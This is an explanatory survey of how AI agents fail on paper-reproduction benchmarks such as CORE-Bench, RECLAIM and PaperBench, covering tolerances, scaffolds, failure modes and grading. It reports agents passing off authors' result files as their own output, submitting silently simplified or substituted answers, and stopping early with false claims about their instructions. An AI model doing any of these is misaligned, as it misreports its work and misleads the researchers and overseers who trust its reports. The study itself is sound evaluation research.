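# How AI agents fail when they try to reproduce published papers

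## What a reproduction benchmark asks of an agent, and how an attempt can fail

Reproducing a published result means repeating the experiment behind it and checking whether the answer is the same. In machine learning and other computational fields, the experiment is a program plus some data, so the work is mostly installing software, running code and reading numbers off the output. Since 2024, several research groups have set AI agents this work by building benchmarks, which are fixed collections of papers with a task for each paper and a rule for scoring the attempt. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical motive, which is that authors could check their own code before publication, and journal editors and conference organisers could check submissions, without the hours of skilled labour each check now takes.

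Agents often fail to reproduce published results. When an agent doesn't get the published number, the fault may lie with the agent or with the paper, and it can be hard to tell which.

An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the output, and decides what to do next and when to stop. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) don't count a system as an agent if a person chooses the next action at every step. To act, the model needs software around it, called a scaffold, which supplies its tools, memory and limits. Claude Code and Codex CLI are two widely used scaffolds. For *RECLAIM*, a benchmark of 100 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple scaffold. It has seven tools, including a command line, a file editor, a checklist for the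 plan and a command that runs a job on a graphics processor (GPU), and it stops the agent after 300 rounds. They kept it simple because each model works best in the scaffold its developers tuned it for, and an elaborate one would have favoured some models over others.

### One attempt, from paper to report

Salunkhe and colleagues' running example is a paper on SharpZO, a method for adapting a model that matches images to text. The target result, the specific number or finding the agent must recover, is an accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a public set of satellite photographs.

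The agent starts by reading the paper's source text and any supplement. It also gets the target value and links to whatever the authors released, but it has to find the settings that produced the value in the paper. Then it downloads the code and data and builds the environment by installing compatible versions of every library the code depends on. This step is often hard. Siegel and colleagues list the usual obstacles: authors do not record their library versions, they worked on a different operating system or type of processor, or an old library does not support new hardware. The RECLAIM agents start from a nearly bare machine, without even PyTorch, a library that much of machine learning depends on.

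Next, the agent chooses which experiment to run. A typical paper reports many runs, with different models, datasets and variants of the method, and only some are relevant to the target. The agent launches its chosen experiment, with the computing time coming out of a fixed budget, and then looks for the result in the output. The number may be in the last line of the terminal or in a folder of unlabelled plots.

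The next step is to compare the agent's number with the published one, which requires a tolerance for how far apart they can be and still count as a reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues use the paper's own stated tolerance, or 5% of the published value if the paper gives none. Under the 5% rule, any SharpZO accuracy from about 75.4% to 83.4% would pass. Only 62 of their 100 targets are values to match within a tolerance; most of the others require the method to beat a baseline or clear a threshold. Siegel and colleagues instead ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range predicted from those runs for a fourth.

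Last, the agent writes a report. In RECLAIM it must state what it ran, what it measured, where it deviated from the authors' release and what blocked it, then pick one of four verdicts: reproduced, partial, not reproduced, or could not run. The run log is separate from this self-report and is the full record of the agent's commands, their output and the agent's messages. Some benchmarks have an LLM judge, a second language model, grade the attempt using a scoring rubric, the run log or both. RECLAIM's judge is instructed to treat the agent's report as unverified and to trace each number back to the command that produced it.

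### Reproduce, replicate, rerun, rebuild

The word "reproduce" covers different tasks, and fields disagree about which. Barba recounts in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) how two consecutive speakers at a 2011 workshop on the subject gave opposite definitions of "replicable" and "reproducible". *Reproducible Workflow* (2020) lists four established approaches to the terms, two of which are the reverse of each other. The survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) describes how the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, swapped its own definitions of the two terms in 2020.

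In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) start from the ACM's terms. They call a result reproducible if a different team can obtain it with the original code and data, and replicable if a different team can obtain it, or something congruent with it, using different code, different data or both. Raff had earlier called his attempts to implement papers without their authors' code "independent reproducibility", in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), but he and his colleagues now classify that study under replicability.

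An agent *reruns* a paper when it executes the authors' code on the authors' data, and *rebuilds* it when it writes the code itself from the description in the text. In a middle case, which Salunkhe and colleagues treat as a separate tier, the authors released code but not the trained model, so the agent has to train the model again before it can measure anything. Testing the claim on new data is a different exercise, and a failure there may only mean that the finding is narrower than its authors hoped. A failed rerun suggests a problem with the software, while a failed rebuild suggests a problem with the text or the new implementation.

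From here on, "reproduce" means recovering the target result by rerunning or rebuilding, and "non-replication" means the conclusion that the paper's result does not hold.

### Five ways for the agent to fail

A hypothetical paper describes an image classifier trained on 50,000 photographs of birds, with some of the training images blurred at random. After 100 passes through the data, the classifier reaches 91% accuracy on a separate test set, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The result is sound, but an agent can still fail to reproduce it in several ways.

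- *Environment failure*: the code will not install or run, because of packages, versions, hardware, paths or permissions. The bird code needs an old library with no build for the agent's processor, and the agent spends the whole session on error messages.
- *Misread method*: the agent runs a procedure that differs from the paper's, because it misunderstood the text or simplified the work. It blurs the test images along with the training images and measures 83%.
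- *Substitution*: the agent uses a different dataset, a different model, a different checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) or a different split of the data into training and test parts. The photographs sit behind a registration form, so it trains on another bird collection and measures 86%. If the report does not mention the swap, the substitution is silent.
- *Truncated run*: the agent cuts the experiment short in samples, seeds, training steps or time, or gives up with budget left. It makes 10 passes through the data instead of 100 and measures 78%.
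- *Loss of coherence*: over a long run the agent loses track of its goal, its plan or its earlier findings. In the second hour it finds and corrects a batch of shifted labels, and in the ninth it trains the final model on the uncorrected file.

The last of these is partly a mechanical problem, because a language model can take in only so much text at once and a long run produces more than that. When the RECLAIM scaffold nears the limit, it replaces older command output with a short placeholder and the location of the full text on disk. The discovery about the labels would still be in a file, but the agent would have to know to reopen it.

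Real attempts can be hard to classify because one problem often leads to another. A difficult installation may use up the time needed for training, so the agent shortens the training, or a download may fail, so the agent uses a different dataset. Salunkhe and colleagues sort their runs into nine outcomes and failure modes, labelling each run by whatever dominated it, but they acknowledge that a run can show more than one mechanism. Counts of each kind of failure therefore depend on judgements about which one dominated.

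### What reaches the observer

Few people who use the result of a reproduction attempt will have watched it, and they may get no number from it. A missing number is almost no evidence about the paper, because the attempt measured nothing. RECLAIM agents can report "could not run" instead of "not reproduced", but a plain success rate across attempts counts both as failures.

An agent may also get a number outside the tolerance, which looks far more like a finding. But the misread, substituted and truncated versions of the bird experiment all end in a plausible accuracy below 91%, and so would a correct reproduction of a paper that had inflated its result. The cause of a miss can be unclear even when the agent follows the right procedure, as happened in 76 of the 400 runs by Salunkhe and colleagues. They say they cannot separate the agent's errors in those runs from ordinary variation between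 seeds and machines, because no human had reproduced the papers on the same computers.

A matching number is some evidence of a successful reproduction, but a grader also needs to check where it came from. The agent often knows the answer before it starts, and many authors release their result files along with their code. In one failure mode in RECLAIM, the agent runs the experiment, gets a result that doesn't match, finds a passing value in the authors' repository and reports that value as its own. A grader can detect this only from the run log.

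Sometimes the observer gets only the verdict "the result did not reproduce", with no number or log. Any of the five failures, or a real fault in the paper, could have caused that verdict.

A *genuine non-replication* is a published result that does not hold when someone properly carries out the described experiment. A *false non-replication* is an agent's own failure that someone treats as evidence against the published result. An agent that honestly reports that a library would not install has failed, but this becomes a false non-replication only if the failure is counted against the paper, whether by a reader, by a judge or in a summary table.

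### How often people fail

Even skilled people fail to reproduce many sound papers, so human success is not a clean standard, and a competent attempt that fails is not enough reason to suspect the paper. Raff tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He reproduced 162 of them (63.5%) and failed on 93.

Raff's standard was not especially high. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For claims of a speed-up by orders of magnitude, matching the order of magnitude was enough, and as a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. An accuracy of 73% on the SharpZO target would just meet the 10% criterion but fail RECLAIM's 5% rule. Raff also stresses that he made all the attempts himself, with his own interests and gaps in knowledge. He reproduced none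 of the papers on Bayesian methods or fairness, and warns against drawing strong conclusions from that.

Having the code helps less than one might expect. Siegel and colleagues went through the results of the 2022 machine-learning reproducibility challenge, in which independent researchers try to reproduce papers from leading venues, and count 18 of 28 papers with code and data as completely reproducible. In six of the 28 cases the participants could not fully reproduce the results even after talking to the authors. That 64% is nearly the same as Raff's figure, but it measures a different job against a stricter standard, so the agreement is probably chance. (Siegel and colleagues also list Raff's study in a table of papers with code and data available, with 82 failures. Raff's own count is 93, and he avoided the code on purpose.)

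Most of Raff's 93 failures were probably not genuine non-replications. He did not record a cause for each, but he recalls the main ones as ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients left for the reader to derive, and unreported settings that turned out to matter a great deal. He rarely suspected that a result was false. He ran into these problems despite being an experienced researcher who worked on the reproductions over years.

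The weaker the reproducer, the less a failed attempt suggests that the paper is wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in ten of those 255 results were wrong and that nobody could reproduce a wrong one. Wrong results would then account for about 26 of Raff's 93 failures, a little over a quarter. An agent that failed on 80% of the same papers would have 204 failures, including the same 26, so only about one in eight would be due to a wrong result.

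Raff also had access to authors, which benchmark agents usually lack. He wrote to them about 50 papers and succeeded with 22 of the 26 where they replied, but only one of the 24 where they did not. He points out that some of that gap may reflect his own motivation after a friendly answer, but asking the author is also the obvious remedy for a missing step, and none of the seven tools in RECLAIM is meant for that. The agents also have less time than he did. His longest successful effort took four and a half years, on and off, and would have counted as a failure if he had stopped after four.

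## Rerunning code that is known to work: CORE-Bench

One way to study how agents fail is to give them only papers whose code runs. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues took 90 papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers deposit "capsules", bundles of code, data and software that other people can run. They reran every capsule before accepting it, so when an agent gets a task wrong, the error comes from the agent or the benchmark and doesn't cast doubt on the paper's finding.

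### The tasks and the tolerance

Siegel and colleagues filtered CodeOcean's 5,090 capsules by ten criteria. The paper had to be public and come from computer science, medicine or social science. The code had to be in Python or R, include a README, start with a fairly simple command, finish within 45 minutes and label its output clearly. They also rejected capsules whose results varied too much between runs, such as one that computed a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

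Half of the 90 papers were for developing agents and half for testing them. For each paper, Siegel and colleagues wrote one to eight questions about the output of a successful run, such as a model's accuracy or the label on an axis. An agent passes the task only if it answers all of them correctly.

The questions are the same at three levels of difficulty. At the Easy level, the agent gets the full output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. At the Medium level, it gets a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions Docker uses to rebuild the authors' software environment, and has to run the code. At the Hard level, it gets the README, the code and the data, and must work out which libraries to install and which command to run. The Hard level is closest to what someone faces with an ordinary paper.

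The tolerance comes from the three manual runs. If their results have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the 95% prediction interval for a fourth run is *m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/3). With three runs, *t* is about 4.3, so the interval extends about five standard deviations on each side. For example, hypothetical accuracies of 80.1%, 80.4% and 80.7% would give a range from 78.9% to 81.9%. But only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the others, *s* is zero and the interval is a single value, which later caused some of the grading errors.

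The target result is whatever the code outputs, which may differ from the number printed in the paper. Siegel and colleagues wanted to measure whether agents can run code, not whether papers report its output correctly, so they saw no need to include irreproducible papers.

### The 2024 agents

Siegel and colleagues tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT to which they added hints for these tasks and an automatic check on the format of the answer file. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, CORE-Agent passed 60% of the Easy test tasks, 58% of the Medium tasks and 21% of the Hard tasks. AutoGPT passed 7% of the Hard tasks.

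Most of the drop therefore came when the agent had to build the environment itself. At the Easy level, where there was nothing to run, the agent mostly failed at finding and reading results. CORE-Agent correctly answered 88% of the questions about text but only 59% of those about figures, and it sometimes looked at the wrong figure.

At the Hard level, agents often tried repeatedly to install the same library. One capsule needed the Python package network-diffusion, but no file listed the required version. The agent installed version 0.14.4, but the code used a component that worked only in version 0.6. The agent realised it might need an older version and searched the web for the right one, but hit its spending limit before finding it. Siegel and colleagues point out that this would be hard for a person too.

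A higher spending limit hardly helped. When Siegel and colleagues raised the limit from $4 to $10 per task on the development papers, GPT-4o's score rose from 26% to 31% and that of the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not change. Successful GPT-4o runs cost $0.54 on average and failed ones $2.59, so the agent usually succeeded early or not at all.

The results also varied from run to run. In three attempts at each Hard test task, CORE-Agent with GPT-4o passed 31% of the tasks at least once but only 9% all three times, so a single failure was weak evidence that the agent could not do a task.

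### How the benchmark was solved

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reported on 3 December 2025 that an agent had scored 95% at the Hard level. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 42% a week earlier with a newer version of CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then submitted a scaffold based on Claude Code, which raised the score to 78%. The last 17 points came from checking the grades by hand. Kapoor's team marked eight answers as correct that the automatic grader had rejected, and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online.

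The model was the same throughout, so it didn't contribute to the 53-point rise. The scaffold mattered a great deal, but its effect varied by model. On the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the older Opus 4.1 scores 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. Kapoor was unsure why, but suggested that the newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models but now hinder strong ones.

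*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 17 points to prediction intervals that were too strict. Kapoor describes a broader set of causes. When the three manual runs agreed exactly, the grader rejected answers that differed only in the last decimal places. Some questions were also ambiguous, and the agent had chosen a valid reading that the graders had not expected.

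### Faults in the benchmark itself

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then searched the run logs of strong agents for more faults. They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard test tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had at least one problem.

The errors in the benchmark made agents look worse than they were. Seven tasks had grading faults, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong answer key, which gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest. In another task, the manual runs had all produced the same answer, but several agents failed it with no visible mistake, so Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. In a task from an early version of a companion test set, the answer depended on whether the code ran under Python 3.6, which the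 authors had used, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries, so an agent could do everything right and still get a different number.

The shortcuts inflated agents' scores. An agent could pass one task by counting the rows marked "TRUE" in a spreadsheet, without running the analysis. In another, it could guess a blue line's label from the order in which a common plotting library assigns colours. Nadgir and colleagues argue that these faults would have been hard to find in 2024, because agents then rarely got far enough to run into them.

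CORE-Bench v1.1 removes 16 tasks, corrects 15 and adds ten, for a total of 39. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent passed all of them, and the next-best agents, which used Codex CLI with OpenAI models, missed one each (97.4%). With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 97.4% runs from 86.8% to 99.5%, so a small difference between top scores is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

Nadgir and colleagues also built CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), a set of 19 tasks mainly from physics, engineering and economics. Twelve Codex CLI agents scored between 84% and 100% on it, which suggests that the skill carries over to other fields. But the last round of corrections covered only runs that the grader had marked wrong, and it led to the removal of five tasks. There may have been good reasons to remove all five, but checking only failures tends to raise the scores.

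### What caused the remaining failures

High scores leave few failures to study, so Nadgir and colleagues pooled ten sets of runs on v1.1. These covered Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in three of four scaffolds. The four scaffolds were CORE-Agent, Claude Code, Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode. Of the 390 attempts, 56 failed. A language model, GPT-5.5, read the logs and assigned each failure one root cause.

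| Root cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong metric or computation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Timeout after repeated failed fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Dependency failure | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Timeout from a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
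| Precision or rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **All failures** | **7** | **3** | **20** | **26** | **56** |
| Attempts | 78 | 78 | 117 | 117 | 390 |

The failures would look very different to an observer depending on the scaffold. With OpenCode, 14 of the 20 failures were timeouts or cases where the agent gave up, and none was a wrong metric or computation. With CORE-Agent, 19 of the 26 failures were wrong computations or fallbacks, which usually leave an answer that looks like a result.

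The time limits explain some of this. Nadgir and colleagues gave CORE-Agent five hours per task and the other scaffolds 45 minutes. An agent with five hours can keep working until it has some answer. But Codex CLI also had the 45-minute limit, and none of its runs in the table timed out.

Many of the timeouts came from unnecessary work. One task was to report a result from a figure about the sharing of political news. In OpenCode, Opus 4.6 ran out of time trying to compile Boom, a package that another package required but the figure did not. In Claude Code, the same model traced the figure to two scripts, ran only those, and finished without Boom. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found the right answer, but it had spent so long on installation that it ran out of time before submitting.

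Most of the failures in the CORE-Agent column come from GPT-5.4, which accounts for 19 of the 26. Opus 4.5 accounts for the other seven, and Opus 4.6 had none. GPT-5.4 passed each of those 19 tasks in another scaffold. Its failed runs in CORE-Agent averaged 36 messages, about the same as its successful runs there, but it needed about 75 to solve the same tasks in Codex CLI. Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that CORE-Agent was cutting the work short, and that the tasks were not too hard for the model.

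Equal scores can also come from different failures. Opus 4.5 passed 82.1% of tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Someone who took each failure to mean that a paper was irreproducible would mislabel different papers depending on whether they used CORE-Agent or OpenCode.

### Repairing the code or rewriting it

When a paper's code breaks, an agent can find the cause and change as little as possible, or it can abandon the code and write its own version. Nadgir and colleagues found that 95.2% of the 269 runs with a targeted fix succeeded, compared with 67.8% of the 59 runs with a rewrite. By those figures, rewrites made up 18% of these runs but accounted for about 19 of the 32 failures.

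On the 26 papers where agents tried both strategies, 96% of the fixes succeeded, compared with 68% of the rewrites, so the gap can't be due only to rewrites happening on harder papers. But there were few runs per paper, and part of the gap could arise because agents rewrite code when the task is already going badly. Weak agents might also be more likely both to rewrite and to fail.

Unlike a targeted fix, a rewrite also changes what the agent is testing. The resulting number comes from the agent's understanding of the method instead of the authors' implementation, so the rerun becomes a partial rebuild. Codex CLI used targeted fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent 49%, which fits the large number of wrong computations in the CORE-Agent column.

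### From a broken installation to a wrong answer

An environment failure is easy to recognise if the agent stops and reports it, but in some of the logs that Nadgir and colleagues describe, the agent did not stop.

One paper tests ways of combining data about drugs. Opus 4.5, running in CORE-Agent, had to report the area under a precision-recall curve, a score between 0 and 1 for how well a method picks out true matches. The code needed rJava, a package that lets R programs use Java. The agent installed and reconfigured Java, but rJava still would not load. It then wrote a simplified calculation that skipped preprocessing the data, and submitted the result.

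That value was wrong (the correct one was 0.4929241), but it was the kind of number the question asked for, so a reader without the log could not tell that a Java package had caused the error. In the terms used for the bird classifier, the agent turned an environment failure into a misread method by simplifying the procedure.

Other attempts at this task failed too. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 could not compile a different R package and rewrote the benchmark with its own preprocessing, which also gave a wrong value. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent computed all four scores but reported the wrong one. But the task was solvable. In OpenCode, Opus 4.5 resolved the version conflicts until the full analysis ran, and GPT-5.4 got around a blocked package by writing a small replacement for the one component of it that the code used.

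The table's row for dependency failures has no entries for CORE-Agent or Claude Code, so the two Opus 4.5 failures must be under another heading, probably wrong computation. The count of six dependency failures therefore understates the number of runs in which a package problem led to failure.

In a second case, the agent had to name the study group with the highest median cardiac concentricity, a measure of the heart's shape. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found that links in its working folder were out of date, and its search for the analysis script stopped one directory too early. It then opened a notebook, a document combining code, results and commentary, from an unrelated analysis of a different dataset. It submitted a group name from the commentary, ending the run after eight messages.

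This was a substitution, and the answer was again of the right type. With the same model, Codex CLI needed 56 messages. File permissions blocked the file paths hardcoded in the script, and after several failed workarounds the agent redirected the input and output and ran the original code. In an appendix, Nadgir and colleagues explain the CORE-Agent failure differently, saying that the scaffold's output format ended the run before the R analysis could start. That explanation points to a fault in the scaffold rather than a careless search, though the two explanations could both be true.

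On another task, broken links left GPT-5.4 with an empty data folder. It again looked elsewhere for an answer, searching the web for the paper's published results, and submitted a score from the wrong experimental condition. If it had picked the right condition, it might have passed without running anything. Opus 4.6 had the same problem in the same scaffold, but it noticed that the links pointed to a different agent's run folder and repaired them. The fault came from the test set-up, not the authors' code.

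CORE-Agent's instructions may have encouraged such answers. In the 2024 version, Siegel and colleagues told the agent to make its best guess if it was unsure and said there was no task it could not do. If the later version kept those lines, an agent with a broken installation had a reason to submit something. The answer file could also contain only the requested values, so an agent that changed the method or the data could not say so there.

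### How confident the agents were

To test whether an agent's own doubts are a useful warning that a run has gone wrong, Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex CLI agents five more times each and asked them after every task how confident they were. The average stated confidence was 32.1%, but 93% of the runs passed.

None of the five agents gave confidence ratings that separated correct from incorrect answers better than random guessing. The agents gave lower ratings in runs with more failed commands, but the number of failed commands did not correlate with success. When an agent expresses doubt about a reproduction, it may only mean that the installation was difficult.

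### Papers without working code

CORE-Bench cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail on an ordinary paper. Authors who deposit a capsule on CodeOcean have done much of the packaging, and fewer than 2% of those capsules are in the benchmark. Kapoor acknowledges that the 45-minute limit on running time and the focus on a few specific results make the tasks easier than real reproduction. All the agents also worked on standard cloud machines, so the scores are little guide to how they would perform on unfamiliar hardware.

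CORE-Bench also does not test whether an agent would recognise a result that does not hold. It contains no such results, and the agent submits values without judging the paper, so an agent that believed every published claim would lose no marks for doing so.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested one of their strongest agents on papers that were not all known to be reproducible. They chose 20 papers with public code, ten from machine learning and ten from social science, with one target result each. They did not know beforehand whether the machine-learning results were reproducible. The Institute for Replication had already assessed the social-science papers, and the team deliberately included two whose results had not reproduced perfectly. Five of the co-authors attempted the 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI at its highest reasoning setting. The agent had instructions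 to stop and ask for help if it could not get past an error after two or three attempts.

Of the 25 runs with the agent, 18 matched the published number (15 exactly and three within tolerance) and seven failed. The success rate was 72%, compared with 97.4% for the same model, scaffold and setting on v1.1, even though a person was there to help. The agent did all the work itself in 19 of the runs. In one of the others, it ran the code on the wrong sample of the data until the person told it to check the paper. In another, it used the settings in the authors' repository, which differed from those used in the paper. Both runs could have produced wrong numbers if no one had been watching.

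People working without the agent did slightly worse, with 15 matches in 25 runs, but five of the ten failed runs hit the three-hour limit.

The seven failures with the agent are harder to interpret than any in CORE-Bench, because here the paper or its code could be at fault. The other attempts on the same papers help a little, since at least one attempt matched the target for 18 of the 20 papers. No paper had more than two runs with the agent, so the two papers that no attempt matched account for at most four of the seven failures. At least three failures were therefore on papers where another attempt recovered the published number.

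## Rebuilding machine-learning papers from scratch: PaperBench and long runs

Agents that can rerun almost any well-packaged paper do much worse when they have to write the code themselves. The best-known test of this is PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) without the authors' code.

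The agent gets the paper and an addendum of clarifications from its authors. It has to produce a repository with a script that runs all the experiments. It may browse the web, but not the authors' repository or anyone else's reimplementation. Starace and colleagues searched the logs for banned addresses and gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them.

When the agent finishes, the graders copy its repository to a fresh machine with one GPU and run the script there. When judging results, they count only the output of this run, which helps them tell real results from numbers the agent typed into a file beforehand.

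The selection of papers favoured the agents in some ways. Starace and colleagues kept only papers that give enough detail to rebuild their experiments, and whose experiments fit on one machine and need no closed models or new human data. They then approached 42 authors, 20 of whom agreed to help write the grading rubrics.

### From graded items to a score

Each rubric is a tree. The root stands for reproducing the whole paper, the branches below it for the main contributions, and the leaves for single requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves between them, and the agent does not see any of them. There are three types of leaf:

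- *Code written* (3,674 items): the source code appears to implement a requirement correctly.
- *Code executed* (4,076 items): a particular experiment ran during the clean run. One item requires that the script evaluate a forecasting method on every listed combination of model and dataset, and record the scores.
- *Result matched* (566 items): the output of the clean run agrees with a finding in the paper. The finding may be a direction instead of a number, such as a drop in the average score when one component of the method is removed.

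Only the third type requires the agent to reproduce a target result. Starace and colleagues added the other two to give partial credit, so that the score would rise gradually as agents improved.

A leaf scores 1 or 0. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is the score of child *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight that the rubric's writers gave it based on its importance. This repeats up to the root. A branch's weight does not depend on how many leaves it has.

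Suppose the hypothetical paper on bird photographs also compares its classifier with one trained on unblurred images. An agent writes correct code for both, but its script makes 10 passes through the data instead of 100, reaches 78% accuracy, and crashes before the comparison.

| Branch (weight) | Item | Type | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Main classifier (3) | Code blurs only the training images | Written | 2 | 1 |
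| | 100 passes completed | Executed | 1 | 0 |
| | Accuracy is about 91% | Matched | 1 | 0 |
| Comparison (1) | Code trains without blurring | Written | 1 | 1 |
| | Both classifiers evaluated | Executed | 1 | 0 |
| | Blurring raises accuracy | Matched | 2 | 0 |

The first branch scores 2/4, or 50%, and the second scores 1/4, or 25%. The total is (3 × 50% + 1 × 25%) / 4, or about 44%, although the agent has not reproduced any results.

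### The 2025 scores

Starace and colleagues ran six models on all 20 papers, usually three times each, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. Their main scaffold, BasicAgent, lets the model decide when to stop. A second scaffold, IterativeAgent, removes that option. The scores below are percentages, and the human row covers only three papers.

| Model and scaffold | Overall | Written | Executed | Matched |
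|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, BasicAgent | 6.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, BasicAgent | 4.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BasicAgent | 3.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, BasicAgent | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
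| o3-mini, IterativeAgent | 8.5 | 16.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 26.0 | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of three people, 48 hours | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

These models are long out of date, but the split between the three types is still informative. The agents wrote a fair amount of plausible code, but it produced almost no results. Judging from the averages, code items seem to carry somewhat more than half the weight in a typical rubric, so nearly all of each agent's score came from code that had not produced a result.

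The submitted scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the graders allowed 12 hours. That is very little time to train the models in a machine-learning paper, so many of the scripts probably crashed, skipped the training or attempted only a small part of it.

The split does not show why an agent failed. It could fail the execution items because a library would not install, because it cut the training short, or because it never wrote the script. Without a script, it automatically scored zero on both execution and results.

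Starace and colleagues also offer PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only the code. o1 scored 43.4% on it with IterativeAgent. o1's scores on the two versions correlate only weakly (*r* = 0.48), so a good score on Code-Dev is a poor guide to whether the code would run and give the right answer.

### Stopping early

When Starace and colleagues read some of the logs, they found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early. The agent would claim that it had completed the whole paper or that it had hit a problem it could not solve. Most often, it justified stopping with the false claim that the instructions required only a partial reproduction.

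In earlier trials, some agents described a plan without carrying it out, and others did not read the whole paper. Starace and colleagues tried to discourage early stopping by renaming the "submit" tool "end task" and telling the agent to use it only when completely finished. This didn't solve the problem, so they built IterativeAgent, which removes the tool and prompts the model at every turn to take only the next step.

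With IterativeAgent, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but the gain came entirely from written code. Its execution score fell from 5.7% to 4.5%, and its result score stayed at zero. Stopping early had therefore lost o1 some partial credit, but it can't have been the main reason o1 reproduced no results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell with IterativeAgent, and Starace and colleagues suspect they had tuned the scaffold's prompts in a way that suited OpenAI's models.

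Newer models still tend to stop early. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) adopts the IterativeAgent approach for this reason when testing Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on PaperBench Code-Dev. Its scaffold sends a reminder that plenty of time is left whenever the agent replies without using a tool. One RECLAIM agent reported a failure with more than half of its computing budget unused, and agents on a set of astrophysics tasks submitted too soon.

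Newer models differ widely in how much of the allowed time they use. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), which tests long engineering tasks rather than paper reproduction, GPT-6 Astra used 95% of the time limit on average, Claude Fable 5.1 used 65%, and Inkling used 8%. The agent ended the work itself in 91% of attempts. Using more time did not always lead to a higher score, since Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score and used 86%.

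### Agents and people over time

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They collected three attempts at each of four papers, assigning people to the papers they felt most confident about. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued, for up to three more weeks of part-time work. Participants received the same instructions as the agents, plus a few practical additions, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

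o1 worked on the papers for 36 hours in IterativeAgent. It was ahead at first, presumably because it could write a lot of code while the people were still reading. But its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. On the three papers where a person worked for 48 hours, the people scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%.

The comparison somewhat favors the people, since their score is the best of three attempts and o1's is an average. With only three papers, the size of the gap is also uncertain. The shape of the curves suggests that o1's limitation was in improving its first draft. It wrote most of its code in the first hour and made little use of the rest of the day to run it and find the mistakes.

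The human scores also show how demanding the rubrics are. Even the best attempts, after 48 hours, earned only 8.9% on matching results.

### How far the LLM judge agrees with people

Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours in early trials, so an LLM judge does it instead. For each leaf, the judge gets the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If the repository is too long to read at once, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads the top ones.

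To check the judge, Starace and colleagues had people grade partial reproductions of five papers, item by item. They used the F1 score to measure how closely the judge matched these grades. The score falls when the judge passes items that people failed or fails items that people passed. A perfect judge scores 1, and random grading scored 0.49. Their chosen judge, o3-mini, scored 0.83 overall, with 0.94 on results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on written code.

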